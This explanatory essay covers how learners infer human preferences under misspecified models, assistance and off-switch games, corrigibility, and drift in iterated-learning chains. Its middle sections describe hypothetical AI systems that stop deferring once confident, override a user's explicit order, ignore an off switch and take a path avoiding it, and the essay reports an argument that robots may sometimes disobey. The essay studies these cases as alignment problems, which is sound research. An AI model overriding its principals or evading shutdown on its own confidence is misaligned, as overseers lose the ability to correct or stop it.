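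The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this learns that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot interprets her feedback as the worst possible for her real goal, so it updates strongly towards the opposite goal. A chat assistant could similarly learn that users prefer long answers if they clicked on the long answer because the short one had failed to load.

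### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from weaknesses

A learner cannot work out the woman's weaknesses along with her wants from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour she shows. If she chooses cake, she may want cake and be fairly good at getting it, want salad but give in to temptation, or care about neither and follow a habit. More observation does not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

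When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given planner and reward function. By this standard, some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the woman wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that each thing she does is what she wants most at that moment. A third is that she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most. A program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few more lines to state any of these.

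Simplicity also hardly distinguishes a reward function from its exact opposite. If you reverse everything the woman wants and replace her planner with one that aims for the worst outcome, the resulting program produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. The learner could therefore be completely wrong about what is good for her and still have a simple theory that fits her behaviour.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is probably much more complicated than these. It would have to include, for instance, the fact that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The formal result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would first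 need to know the right explanation.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. One might be that a choice a person regrets is probably a mistake. Developers can build such assumptions into a learner, but it cannot learn them from observing choices, however many it sees.

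If the learner asks the woman what she wants, her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the learner still needs some assumption about when people are honest and know their own minds. Even the order of the questions in a survey can change the values that people report. Still, the learner is in a much better position than one might expect from the theorem, because even a modest assumption, such as "people's calm statements about their goals are usually roughly true", would rule out most of the absurd explanations.

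### How much a small modelling error matters

The cake learner makes a large error, since it expects somebody who wants salad to order it most of the time. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that even a nearly correct model of people can, in the worst case, lead to badly wrong conclusions about what they want. Under an extra condition, it is reasonable to expect a nearly correct model to give nearly correct conclusions.

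Hong and colleagues studied the worst case in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They proved that even if a person's behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, the learner can still infer a reward function very far from the true one. The proof places the tiny differences at exactly the actions the learner observes, which they consider too contrived to be likely in practice.

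Their positive result requires the probabilities of people's choices to respond to their wants in a regular way. Roughly, as chocolate becomes more rewarding to someone who already prefers it to vanilla, she never switches back to vanilla. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward settings and $\tilde\theta$ for the ones the learner infers, then

$$\text{average of } \lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{divergence between the person and the model}),$$

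where $c$ is larger the more sharply choices depend on the settings. If developers halve the divergence, they halve the limit on the squared error. This is consistent with the cake example. If the woman values salad by the same 0.85, the model predicts that she will order cake 30% of the time, and the divergence from her actual 70% is 0.34 per lunch, which is large.

Hong and colleagues also tested ten real people, who played a game of steering a lunar lander to a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position from a program trained to imitate them. As its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards their real play, its estimates of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sudden large errors.

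Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way this work measures error. Multiplying every reward by a million gives a very distant reward function that recommends the same behaviour, while two reward functions made of tiny numbers can be very close and recommend opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only if two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. By that measure, with the common models of behaviour, even a very small error about how people act can make the inferred reward function very wrong.

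They found the same for the discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If the learner's rate differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

The reason is that some rewards cancel out. Suppose each situation $s$ has an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and every step earns a bonus of $0.99\,\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$. For someone who discounts at 0.99, the discounted bonuses along a path add up to an amount that depends only on where the path begins, so they never affect her choices. A learner that assumes 0.99 treats reward functions with and without these bonuses as equivalent. But if she really discounts at 0.989, each step has an extra $0.001\,\Phi(\text{next})$ that doesn't cancel. Where $\Phi$ is a million, this extra reward is 1,000, which may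 outweigh everything else she cares about.

This would happen only if the learner picked a reward function with enormous hidden bonuses, and a learner that prefers small numbers might never pick one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the range of reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the range still includes the true one. The experiments by Hong and colleagues have the opposite weakness, because only one number was unknown in each task, such as the position of the pad, which left few ways to be wrong. Together, the results make it plausible that better models of people usually help, but they don't guarantee it for something as complicated as a person's values. Even a small modelling error also repeats in every round, so it does not average out.

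### Deference that comes from doubt

Whether a learner's wrong conclusion does lasting harm depends on whether people can still overrule it. One well-known way to make a system accept being overruled is to keep it unsure what people want.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley developed this idea in what researchers now call assistance games. A person and a robot share the goal of getting the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from her behaviour. In one version, the off-switch game, the robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

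Suppose the plan will either gain the person 10 points or lose her 10, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is good. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits for her to decide, and she can tell good plans from bad ones, she allows the plan only when it is good, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving her in control, even if nobody programmed it to obey.

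If she makes the wrong call 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. More generally, let $p$ be the robot's probability that the plan is good and $\varepsilon$ the person's error rate. With equal stakes on both sides, as here, waiting is better than acting when

$$1 - p > \varepsilon.$$

The robot defers as long as it is more likely to be wrong about the plan than she is.

### When the doubt runs out

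As the robot learns, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. If $p$ rises to 95%, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.5, so the robot acts without waiting. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a system has learned all it can from a person, it has already taken her likely objections into account, so a further objection gives it no reason to stop.

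*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, argues that disobedience is not a problem in itself. A self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model does at least as well for its owner as one that follows every order, and better if she makes mistakes. As such a robot learns, it comes to obey her exactly when her order is the best one available. Less rational owners gain more from such a robot in the end, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

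The defence works if the robot's confidence is justified, but Milli and colleagues say a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong in some way. Suppose an assistant has learned about the woman from 100 lunches and now orders for her. One morning she tells it to order salad. According to its model, she prefers cake and picks salad by mistake 30% of the time, and the chance that she really prefers salad is less than one in ten thousand. The assistant therefore treats her request as a mistake, records it as one more data point and orders cake.

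The same can happen if a model leaves out something that people care about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks a relevant feature of the options obeys less than it should, and may do its owner more harm than a robot that follows every order. For example, if a delivery robot's model includes only speed and cost, it can't explain why an owner who dislikes noise would order it to take a quieter route that is slower and more expensive, so it can only conclude that she made an error. Irrelevant extra features make a robot more obedient, but it still does better than one that follows every order.

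In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyzes games in which a programming error removes a system's reason to defer to a person. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that its code contains a sign error, which makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever she tells it. She then loses 50 points in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Since no game can gain her more than 2, she is better off without the system.

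An off switch does not help, because the faulty system ignores it. Carey then hard-coded the system to obey the switch, which made the game worth 0.9 to the person. But when he added a path that avoided the switch, the system took that path.

These are small games with errors chosen to make the point, and a sign error that counts a disaster as a success is an extreme case. The general argument does not depend on it. The proof that an uncertain robot will defer to a person assumes that the robot has the correct probabilities for what the person may want. Carey argues that a developer who relied on this proof would need a system that was uncertain about everything that could matter and had no bugs in how it handled that uncertainty. The proof therefore does not cover cases where the developers got something wrong, which are the cases an off switch is meant for.

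### Keeping the learner unsure

One remedy is to give the learner more hypotheses. Suppose the lunch assistant also considers that the woman wants salad but gives in to temptation. Both explanations predict cake 70% of the time, so if it starts out considering them equally likely, it still will after 10,000 lunches. Its 50% chance of being wrong about what she wants is larger than the error rate it expects of her, so it has reason to ask her and do what she says. This is the best case for Russell's approach. A learner with a wide enough range of hypotheses stays unsure as long as the data leave the question open, so Milli and colleagues recommend models that may be too complex over ones that may be too simple.

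To resolve its doubt, the learner needs data that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. If the woman orders a day ahead, with no cake in sight, temptation should matter less. Say she has an 80% chance of ordering salad in advance if the temptation hypothesis is true, and a 30% chance if she simply likes cake. Three advance orders for salad would then raise the probability of the temptation hypothesis from 50% to 95%. This inference relies on the normative assumption that people's plans reflect their values better than their impulses do. If she was ordering in front of a colleague she wanted to impress, the assistant may again have become sure of something false.

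Researchers have also tried to have systems learn people's biases from data, and Hong and colleagues report that earlier attempts had mixed results. Inferring a person's false beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls made the inferred rewards more accurate. But researchers who tried to learn biases of any kind from people's behavior on many similar tasks concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

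A robot can also check its model before trusting it. In a method proposed by Milli and colleagues, which Carey describes, the robot follows every order for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted them. Poor predictions suggest that the model is missing something, so the robot should keep obeying. This check could catch the delivery robot whose model leaves out noise, but it would miss the lunch assistant's mistaken belief that the woman prefers cake, because that assistant predicts her orders as well as anyone can.

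The last option is to stop relying on the system's uncertainty about what a person wants to make it defer to her. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a system five separate goals in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch working, honesty, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task itself. The weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proved that in a one-step off-switch game such a system always waits for the person, however sure it is about what she wants. If it learns the goals imperfectly, the upper limit on how often it breaks a rule rises in proportion to the error.

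This design removes the problem of fully updated deference, but it also gives up the advantage that Milli and colleagues found in robots that sometimes disobey. The results also depend on the person's choices. Nayebi showed that a system can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, and his guarantee of a benefit assumes an overseer who switches the system off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping. A lunch assistant built this way would ask the woman every day, and if she answered as she orders now, it would bring her cake 70% of the time.

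## Why a chain of learners converges on its prior

The lunch assistant received new choices from a real person in every round and misread them. In a copying round, where each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, a learner can interpret its data perfectly and still end up wrong about what people want. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, proved that as a chain of such learners grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the probability their shared prior assigns to it, whatever the first learner saw. In their longer 2007 paper, Griffiths and Kalish suggest that languages, legends, religious concepts and social norms (the closest their work comes to human values) will come to match the biases of the people who pass them on.

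### From 80 to 20

Suppose the company wants its assistant to give the right amount of detail, scored on a scale without fixed ends. Users would, on reflection, want a score of 80. The learner's prior for the score users want is a bell curve centred on 20, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the centre) of 15. In the first round, the company asks 25 users. Their replies scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of 25, so their average is typically off by about 5.

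With bell curves, Bayes' rule puts the estimate between the centre of the prior and the average of the data:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\times 20 + w \times \text{average}, \qquad w = \frac{15^2}{15^2+5^2} = 0.9.$$

If the average is 80, the learner's estimate is 74, which is not bad for a learner that expected 20.

The company then stops asking. It trains each new model on 25 answers from the model before, and the answers scatter around that model's own target just as the users' replies scattered around 80. The second model sees answers that average about 74, so its expected estimate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 74 = 68.6. Each further round removes another tenth of the remaining distance to 20. After $t$ rounds the expected estimate is

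$$20 + 60 \times 0.9^{t},$$

which is 40.9 after ten rounds and 27.3 after twenty.

Each learner in the chain reasons sensibly. The first has good reason to adjust 80 towards 20, because 25 scattered replies could be misleading. The second makes the same adjustment to data that already contain the first learner's, and so do later learners in turn. Griffiths and Kalish explain the general result by noting that the original data are a single piece of information, while the prior has a new effect in every round.

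### The proof

Write $h$ for a hypothesis about what people want and $d$ for the data that a learner sees. All the learners share a prior $P(h)$. Each produces data from its hypothesis with probabilities $P(d \mid h)$, and its successor samples from the posterior, which means that it picks a new hypothesis $h'$ at random with probability $P(h' \mid d)$. A sampling learner whose posterior for thoroughness is 43% adopts thoroughness 43% of the time. The chance that $h$ gives way to $h'$ in one round is then

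$$Q(h' \mid h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d \mid h).$$

Each model learns only from the previous model's output, so its hypothesis depends on the previous model's hypothesis and on no earlier one. This makes the sequence of hypotheses a Markov chain.

The prior is a stationary distribution of this chain, and counting models in an example shows why. The earlier learner's prior gives brevity 80% and thoroughness 20%. In this example, a thorough model writes a long answer 90% of the time and a brief model does so 30% of the time. If the current models in 1,000 separate chains match the prior, 200 are thorough and 800 are brief. Each model writes one answer for its successor. The thorough models write 180 long answers and 20 short ones, and the brief models write 240 long and 560 short.

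A successor that receives a long answer calculates that 180 of the 420 long answers come from thorough models, so it becomes thorough with probability 180/420, and about 180 successors do. A successor that receives a short answer becomes thorough with probability 20/580, and about 20 do. The new generation therefore has about 200 thorough models and 800 brief ones, as before.

The algebra makes the same count for any set of hypotheses. If the current hypotheses follow the prior, the probability of $h'$ in the next round is

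$$\sum_h Q(h' \mid h)P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)P(d).$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(h' \mid d)P(d)$ equals $P(d \mid h')P(h')$. The sum becomes $P(h')\sum_d P(d \mid h')$, which equals the prior, $P(h')$, because the probabilities of all possible data given $h'$ add up to one.

This proves that a chain that has reached the prior stays there. To reach the prior from any starting point, a chain must be able to get from every hypothesis to every other in some number of rounds, and it must not run in a fixed cycle. If all 1,000 models start out thorough, about 389 are thorough after one round, 245 after two and 211 after three. But if thorough models wrote only long answers and brief models only short ones, a chain would keep whichever style it started with. Griffiths and Kalish found that, in their two-language example, any overlap between the languages or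 any noise in what speakers produce prevents this.

Statisticians had been using the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, for decades. When they cannot draw directly from a complicated distribution, they redraw one unknown at a time, given the current values of the others, until the draws follow that distribution. A chain of learners does this by alternately drawing a hypothesis given the data and data given the hypothesis. Statisticians usually keep some real observations fixed, which shape the result, but a chain of learners has no fixed observations, so only the prior shapes its result.

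A chain of sampling learners converges on the whole prior distribution, so the models' scores keep varying from round to round rather than settling at 20. In the long run, about two-thirds of the scores fall between 5 and 35, the same share as under the prior. The users' original 80 has no influence on this long-run distribution.

### Why more data only delay the drift

If each model trains on 250 of its predecessor's answers instead of 25, the weight on the data rises from 0.9 to about 0.989, and the drift is about ten times slower. The expected estimate is then 73.7 after ten rounds and 39.9 after 100, but its limit is still 20.

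Griffiths and Kalish checked this in a simulation with 260 possible languages. In four of them, each part of a word stood for a part of the meaning, and in the other 256 the words were arbitrary. Each language's share of the chain roughly matched its prior probability, whether each learner heard one, three or ten examples. But with ten examples, a single language could dominate for hundreds of generations.

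In such a chain with 250 answers per round, the expected score drops by less than a point each month, which is easy to miss in the noise. A company that watched the chain for a year might well think it had converged, even though almost all of the drop was still to come.

### Learners that report their best estimate

A learner has the best chance of matching its predecessor if it adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, so to an engineer this seems more sensible than sampling. Griffiths and Kalish note that some common methods of training neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

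In the detail example, the expected scores are the same for both kinds of learner. The difference is in how far a chain strays from 20 in the long run. Let $V$ be the variance of the models' scores, which is the standard deviation squared. The average of 25 answers adds a variance of 25, and the learner then shrinks every deviation from 20 by a factor of 0.9, which multiplies the variance by 0.81. For learners that report their best estimate, the variance therefore stops changing when

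$$V = 0.81\,(V + 25),$$

so $V$ is about 107. That is 47% of the prior's variance of 225. Sampling learners add the variance of their own random draw, 22.5, in each round, and this brings $V$ back up to exactly 225. For other weights on the data, best-estimate learners end with $w/(1+w)$ of the prior's variance. The share is never more than half, and it falls as the data become scarcer.

Scores near 20 are therefore more common in chains of best-estimate learners than under the prior. The score is above 50 in about 2.3% of rounds in a sampling chain, but in only about 0.2% of rounds in a best-estimate chain.

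The exaggeration can be much larger when the learner has to choose between separate hypotheses. In the conference paper *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, which preceded their 2007 journal article of the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths studied miniature languages with four meanings. Each meaning belongs to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to different conjugations, so there are 256 possible languages. The learners had a weak preference for regularity. Before seeing any data, they gave a language with all its meanings in one class 1.7 times the probability of one with every meaning in a different class. The four fully regular languages had a combined prior probability of 2.3%.

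Sampling learners would speak one of these four languages 2.3% of the time in the long run. Best-estimate learners did so 58% of the time when each heard ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three.

In a two-language case from Griffiths and Kalish, half of all examples fit both languages equally well, and speakers make an error 5% of the time. An example that fits both languages is no evidence either way, so a best-estimate learner always chooses the language its prior favours, however slightly. In the long run, about 95% of speakers use the favoured language, whether its prior probability was 51% or 94%.

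So nobody can infer how strong a bias is from how much it dominates the result. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes this point about features found in nearly all human languages, which may come from quite weak biases in the people who learn them. Similarly, the company's training method could have a barely measurable lean towards long answers and still produce an assistant that almost always writes them, if the data often don't show which length people prefer.

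Best-estimate learners can also lose part of the prior. In *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009) simulated learners that gave three hypotheses prior probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. In one setting, the chain ended up using all three equally often. This can happen when every piece of evidence is strong enough to overrule the prior. So the usual claim that iterated learning converges to the prior is strictly true only of learners that sample.

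### Bringing people back into the loop

The theorem also assumes that each learner's data come entirely from its predecessor. Suppose instead that a share $f$ of each round's data comes from users, that the rest comes from the previous model, and that the learner cannot tell which is which. If the previous model's score is $m$, the data average $80f + (1-f)m$. The expected score stops changing at

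$$m^{*} = 20 + 60 \times \frac{wf}{1 - w + wf}.$$

The limit is 20 with no human data, 48.4 when a tenth of the data is human, 69.1 when half is, and 74 when all of it is. A little human data has a large effect because it enters in every round, as the prior does. The first tenth raises the limit by about 28 points, while the last half adds only about 5.

This is the earlier recursion for a deferential system, $e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + d$, with its terms filled in. The error $e_t$ is the distance from 80. Each round adds $d = 6$ points because the learner gives one-tenth weight to a prior 60 points from what people want. The share corrected is $c = 0.1 + 0.9f$. When $f$ is zero, the error settles at 60 points, and when $f$ is a tenth, it settles at 31.6. Christiano's hope and the convergence theorem can both be right because they describe the same process with different amounts of human data.

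A tenth of 25 items is two and a half human replies per round. A learner that saw only those replies, and no model answers, would also have an expected estimate of 48.4. The formula implies that the two estimates match exactly for every value of $f$, so in the long run the model-written data do not bring the average closer to what people want. If the company increases each round to 250 items and keeps the human share at a tenth, the limit rises to 74, because each round now has 25 human replies.

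Even with purely human data, the learner stops 6 points short because it restarts from its prior each round and discards the earlier replies. If it pools the replies instead, it has 250 of them after ten rounds, gives them a weight of about 0.989, and reaches 79.3. The gap keeps shrinking as replies accumulate. This gives engineers a strong reason to keep old comparisons between rounds, provided that people's wishes have not changed and the comparisons are still relevant to what the new model writes.

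Perfors and Navarro (2014) reached a similar conclusion about language. The original theorem leaves out the world that speakers talk about. When what people say also depends on the things and events around them, the chain ends closer to what a learner would conclude from those things and events than to the prior.

### Several teachers

So far each model has had one predecessor. Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem to very large populations in which each learner gets all its data from one randomly chosen member. The proportion of learners holding each hypothesis then converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. They also assumed that every hypothesis was equally good at attracting new learners, and warned that selection could easily upset the result.

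In practice, a model's training data may come from many earlier models. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated a large population with two languages. Each learner had a 60% prior for the first language, heard three utterances with an error rate of 5%, and then chose one language. When all three utterances came from one speaker, 60% of the population ended up speaking the first language, as the theorem predicts. When each utterance could come from a different speaker, one language took over almost completely. If the two languages began with equal numbers of speakers, the first ended with 98% of the population. If the first began with less than about 45%, the second took over, even though every learner's prior favored the first.

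The reason is that Smith's learners expected all the utterances to come from one speaker. If two utterances out of three fit the first language, such a learner must explain the third as an error. The first language is then 19 times as likely as the second to have produced the data, although it fits only twice as many utterances. After taking the prior into account, the learner adopts the first language 97% of the time. Such learners exaggerate whatever majority they see, so the majority grows in each generation.

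More data also changed the result in Smith's population, but in the opposite direction from best-estimate chains. When the prior for one language was 51%, that language's share ended up at about half if learners heard one utterance each, and at 99.7% if they heard five.

Ferdinand and Zuidema found that the theorem fails with as few as two teachers. They explained that data from two speakers with different languages follow a mixture of the two, and a learner whose hypotheses each describe a single speaker has no hypothesis for that mixture. This learner is misspecified in the same sense as the one whose model left out temptation. Burkett (2010) showed that if learners can acquire several languages, and expect strongly enough that the people around them speak several, the prior again determines the outcome much as it does in a simple chain.

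Having several teachers therefore does not remove a copying chain's biases. It can make the outcome depend on the starting point, so that an early majority becomes permanent. This would be good if most of the first models happened to be close to what people want, but the process does not favour that majority over any other.

### Learners with different priors

Successive models rarely have identical priors, since developers change the architecture and the earlier training. One might expect a mixed chain to end at the average of the learners' priors, and Ferdinand and Zuidema found something similar when they simulated sampling learners. The mixed population ended at the average of the results that each kind of learner produced alone. Mixed populations of best-estimate learners followed no such simple rule.

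Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in *When extremists win* that even a chain of sampling learners can end far from the learners' average expectation. They simulated people learning how often a grammatical rule applies. Half of the learners weakly expected it to apply in 67% of sentences, and half strongly expected it to apply in 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain containing both groups ended at 27%.

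The weights on the data account for this. If learners of kind $i$ have a prior centred on $\mu_i$ and give the data a weight of $w_i$, a chain with equal numbers of each kind ends on average at

$$\frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i (1-w_i)}.$$

Each prior counts in proportion to one minus the weight its learner gives the data. If every learner gives the data the same weight, the chain ends at the plain average of the priors. Suppose half of the company's models have the prior centred on 20 and give the data a weight of 0.9, while the other half have a prior centred on 80 and give the data a weight of 0.5. The chain ends at 70. The learners that give the data less weight happen to be right here, but their prior would count just as much if they were wrong.

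A small minority of strongly biased learners can shift a whole population. In another simulation by Navarro and colleagues, 95% of the learners had no preference about the rule and 5% were almost certain that it always applied. The population ended up following the rule nearly 80% of the time. When the learners reported best estimates instead of sampling, almost everyone followed it by the hundredth round. In a series of models, one generation with an unusually rigid bias could therefore influence many of its successors, though the influence would fade if no later generation shared the bias.

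Learners that share a prior can also go wrong by misjudging how their predecessors reached their conclusions. Navarro and colleagues describe a jury whose members vote in turn on a thin notepad, so each can read the previous vote from the dents on the page. Each juror has heard the trial and gives the plaintiff's case a 60% chance of being right. Each also treats the previous vote as new evidence that is 90% reliable, although the juror who cast it heard the same trial. In the long run, about 67% of jurors vote for the plaintiff, more than the 60% prior, because they count the same evidence twice.

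### What carries over to preference learning

The theorem applies most directly to copying rounds. Whether language models behave like the learners in the proof is an empirical question, as it is for people, whom psychologists have studied in similar chains. But the basic reason for the drift is that any learner has to fill the gaps in its data with its own bias, and this does not require exact Bayesian reasoning.

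Drift towards the prior is harmful only where the prior is wrong. If the learner's prior were centred on 80, the copying chain would stay around 80. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may well have a sensible prior about many things that people want. But developers collect preferences mainly on questions where they do not trust that prior.

When people supply all the data and the learner pools them, the prior loses influence, but any error in people's judgments remains. If users click as though they wanted a score of 95, the learner's estimate after ten rounds of pooled clicks will be about 94, which is further from what they actually want than its estimate after one round with good data.

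A deferential system can also ask users questions, whereas the learners in the theorem take whatever data arrive. If the model in round 20, with its expected score of 27.3, asks 25 users the question and sets aside everything it learned from its predecessor, its expected estimate returns to 74 in a single round. In this example, that undoes twenty rounds of drift, as long as the users are still there to answer.

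If a model's deference depends on its uncertainty, as in the off-switch game, it may not ask users after drifting, because drift does not increase its uncertainty. A learner with this prior and 25 answers always ends up with a posterior standard deviation of about 4.7, whether the answers came from users or from a long line of models. The round-20 model typically estimates that users want a score between about 18 and 37, and it is as confident in this as the first model was in its estimate of 74.

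The model would be much less sure if it knew where its data came from. Suppose it knows that the answers have passed through 19 earlier sampling learners with the same prior as its own. The correct standard deviation for what the users originally wanted is then

$$15 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.9^{39}} \approx 14.9,$$

against 15 before it saw any data at all. Such a model would have nearly as much reason to consult people as one that had never been trained. A record of which data came from people and which from models is therefore worth keeping for the learner's own use, since without it even a system that is willing to ask cannot tell when it should.

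## Experiments with chains of human learners

The convergence theorem describes ideal Bayesian learners who share a prior. People forget things, lose interest and disagree with one another, so they might not behave the same way. Psychologists test whether they do by running chains in which each person learns from the previous person's answers.

### From a falling line to a rising one

In an experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, 288 psychology students learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. A student saw a horizontal bar, moved a slider to guess the height of the vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, she made 50 more guesses without correction, half for widths she had not seen before. The next student saw these guesses as the correct heights during training. Nobody told the students that their answers would train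 anyone else.

The experimenters ran 32 chains of nine students. In eight chains, the first student learned a rising straight line, in which wider bars went with taller ones. In the others, the first student learned a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a set of random pairs. Earlier research had found that people expect a rising line before they have seen much data, and that they learn it fastest. The theorem therefore predicted that chains would drift towards the rising line whatever the first student learned. Twenty-eight chains settled on it, usually within a few students. Three settled on the falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

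The chains that began with random pairs had no pattern to lose, so those that began with the falling line are better evidence. Their first students had 50 corrected examples of a simple rule, yet only two of the eight chains settled on it. A chain of nine students is too short to show the long-run distribution, though. The figure of 28 out of 32 also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer rising lines, since a chain of best-estimate learners can turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result.

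### Categories with a known bias

In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) came closer to measuring the prior itself. They drew eight kinds of cartoon amoebae, whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" was any four of the eight. Some species follow a one-feature rule, such as "all those with black nuclei". Others need two features, or a rule with an exception. Psychologists had known since the 1960s which species people find hard to learn.

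Each participant saw two members of a species and picked the whole species from the 15 candidates that contained both. The computer then drew two members of the species she had picked and, some trials later, asked her again. She learned from her own earlier answers in six separate chains of ten rounds, which started from different types of species. Of the 117 participants, 69 stayed in the analysis. The rest seemed to be answering at random.

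Griffiths and colleagues used the participants' choices to estimate a prior, which gave the one-feature species a combined probability of 69%. A Bayesian model with this prior predicted the course of the chains with a correlation of 0.99, and the starting species had little effect after two or three rounds. In a second experiment, people saw three members of the species, which left only five possible answers. The drift was much slower, and one-feature species were still becoming more common after ten rounds. The theory predicts this slower drift when learners get more data.

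Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from the same choices that made up the chains, so the close fit mainly shows that people's choices were consistent with one another, as a Bayesian learner's would be. One result contradicted earlier research. The species that people had found hardest to learn, in which any two members match on exactly one feature, was more popular than any single species defined by a rule with an exception. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants had to memorise examples, whereas theirs could see every option on the screen and notice how symmetrical this one was. If so, a person's inductive bias depends partly on how the question is presented, and raters who compare two answers side by side may have a different bias from raters who judge one answer at a time.

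Using one person per chain guarantees a shared prior, as the theorem requires, but it may understate the drift in a chain of different learners. *The evolution of category systems within and between learners* argues that chains of different people should end up with simpler categories, because people vary in their beliefs and in how they represent what they see.

### Learners who can also see the world

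In both experiments the learners had nothing to go on except earlier answers. People who learn a language also see the things that others are talking about. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, worked out what difference this makes. If $h$ is a language, $x$ is a set of things a learner sees, and $Q(x)$ is how often the world presents that set, then in the long run the probability of finding the chain at language $h$ is approximately

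$$\pi(h) \approx \sum_x P(h \mid x)\,Q(x).$$

The term $P(h \mid x)$ is how plausible the learner finds the language after seeing the objects but before hearing any words. Suppose learners initially give 80% to languages that sort objects by colour and 20% to those that sort by size. They then see objects that come in two clearly separate sizes, which they consider nine times more likely if the language sorts by size. The odds for size rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and the chain ends with a size language 69% of the time instead of 20%. If learners see nothing, the formula returns the prior. The formula holds only if each learner sees a fair sample of the world and treats it as a hint about the language. Griffiths and Kalish had assumed that learners do not treat what they see as a hint.

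Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that differed in size and brightness. The first person in each chain learned random three-letter words for half of the squares and then named all 36. In one condition, the squares were either small or large, with a gap between the two groups. In another, they were either dark or light, and in a third, they varied evenly. Each condition had two chains of 20 people.

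After 20 people, the languages in the size condition grouped squares mostly by size, and those in the colour condition mostly by colour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a given grouping and 0 is chance level, the languages scored about 0.7 for the grouping that fit their condition and less than 0.1 for the other. With evenly spaced squares, the languages matched neither grouping. Two chains per condition is a small sample, but the difference is large and in the predicted direction.

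Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, asked when knowledge builds up over generations. Their learners also had to work out a curve, but each made some direct observations in addition to receiving information from the previous learner. Beppu and Griffiths concluded that knowledge accumulates only if people communicate their beliefs about the curve, not just examples of it.

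In the earlier example of the assistant's level of detail, suppose each model passed its successor its belief ("about 74, give or take 5") instead of 25 answers. The successor could then build on all the users' replies so far, just as it could if the replies were pooled.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objected that communicating beliefs cannot be the only way for knowledge to build up, because then nobody could explain how our ancestors acquired the ability to communicate them. She agreed that it helps knowledge build up faster. It also passes on mistakes efficiently. The lunch assistant that took a weakness for cake as a preference would confidently pass that false belief to its successor, which would treat it as established.

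### Why languages do not collapse into one word

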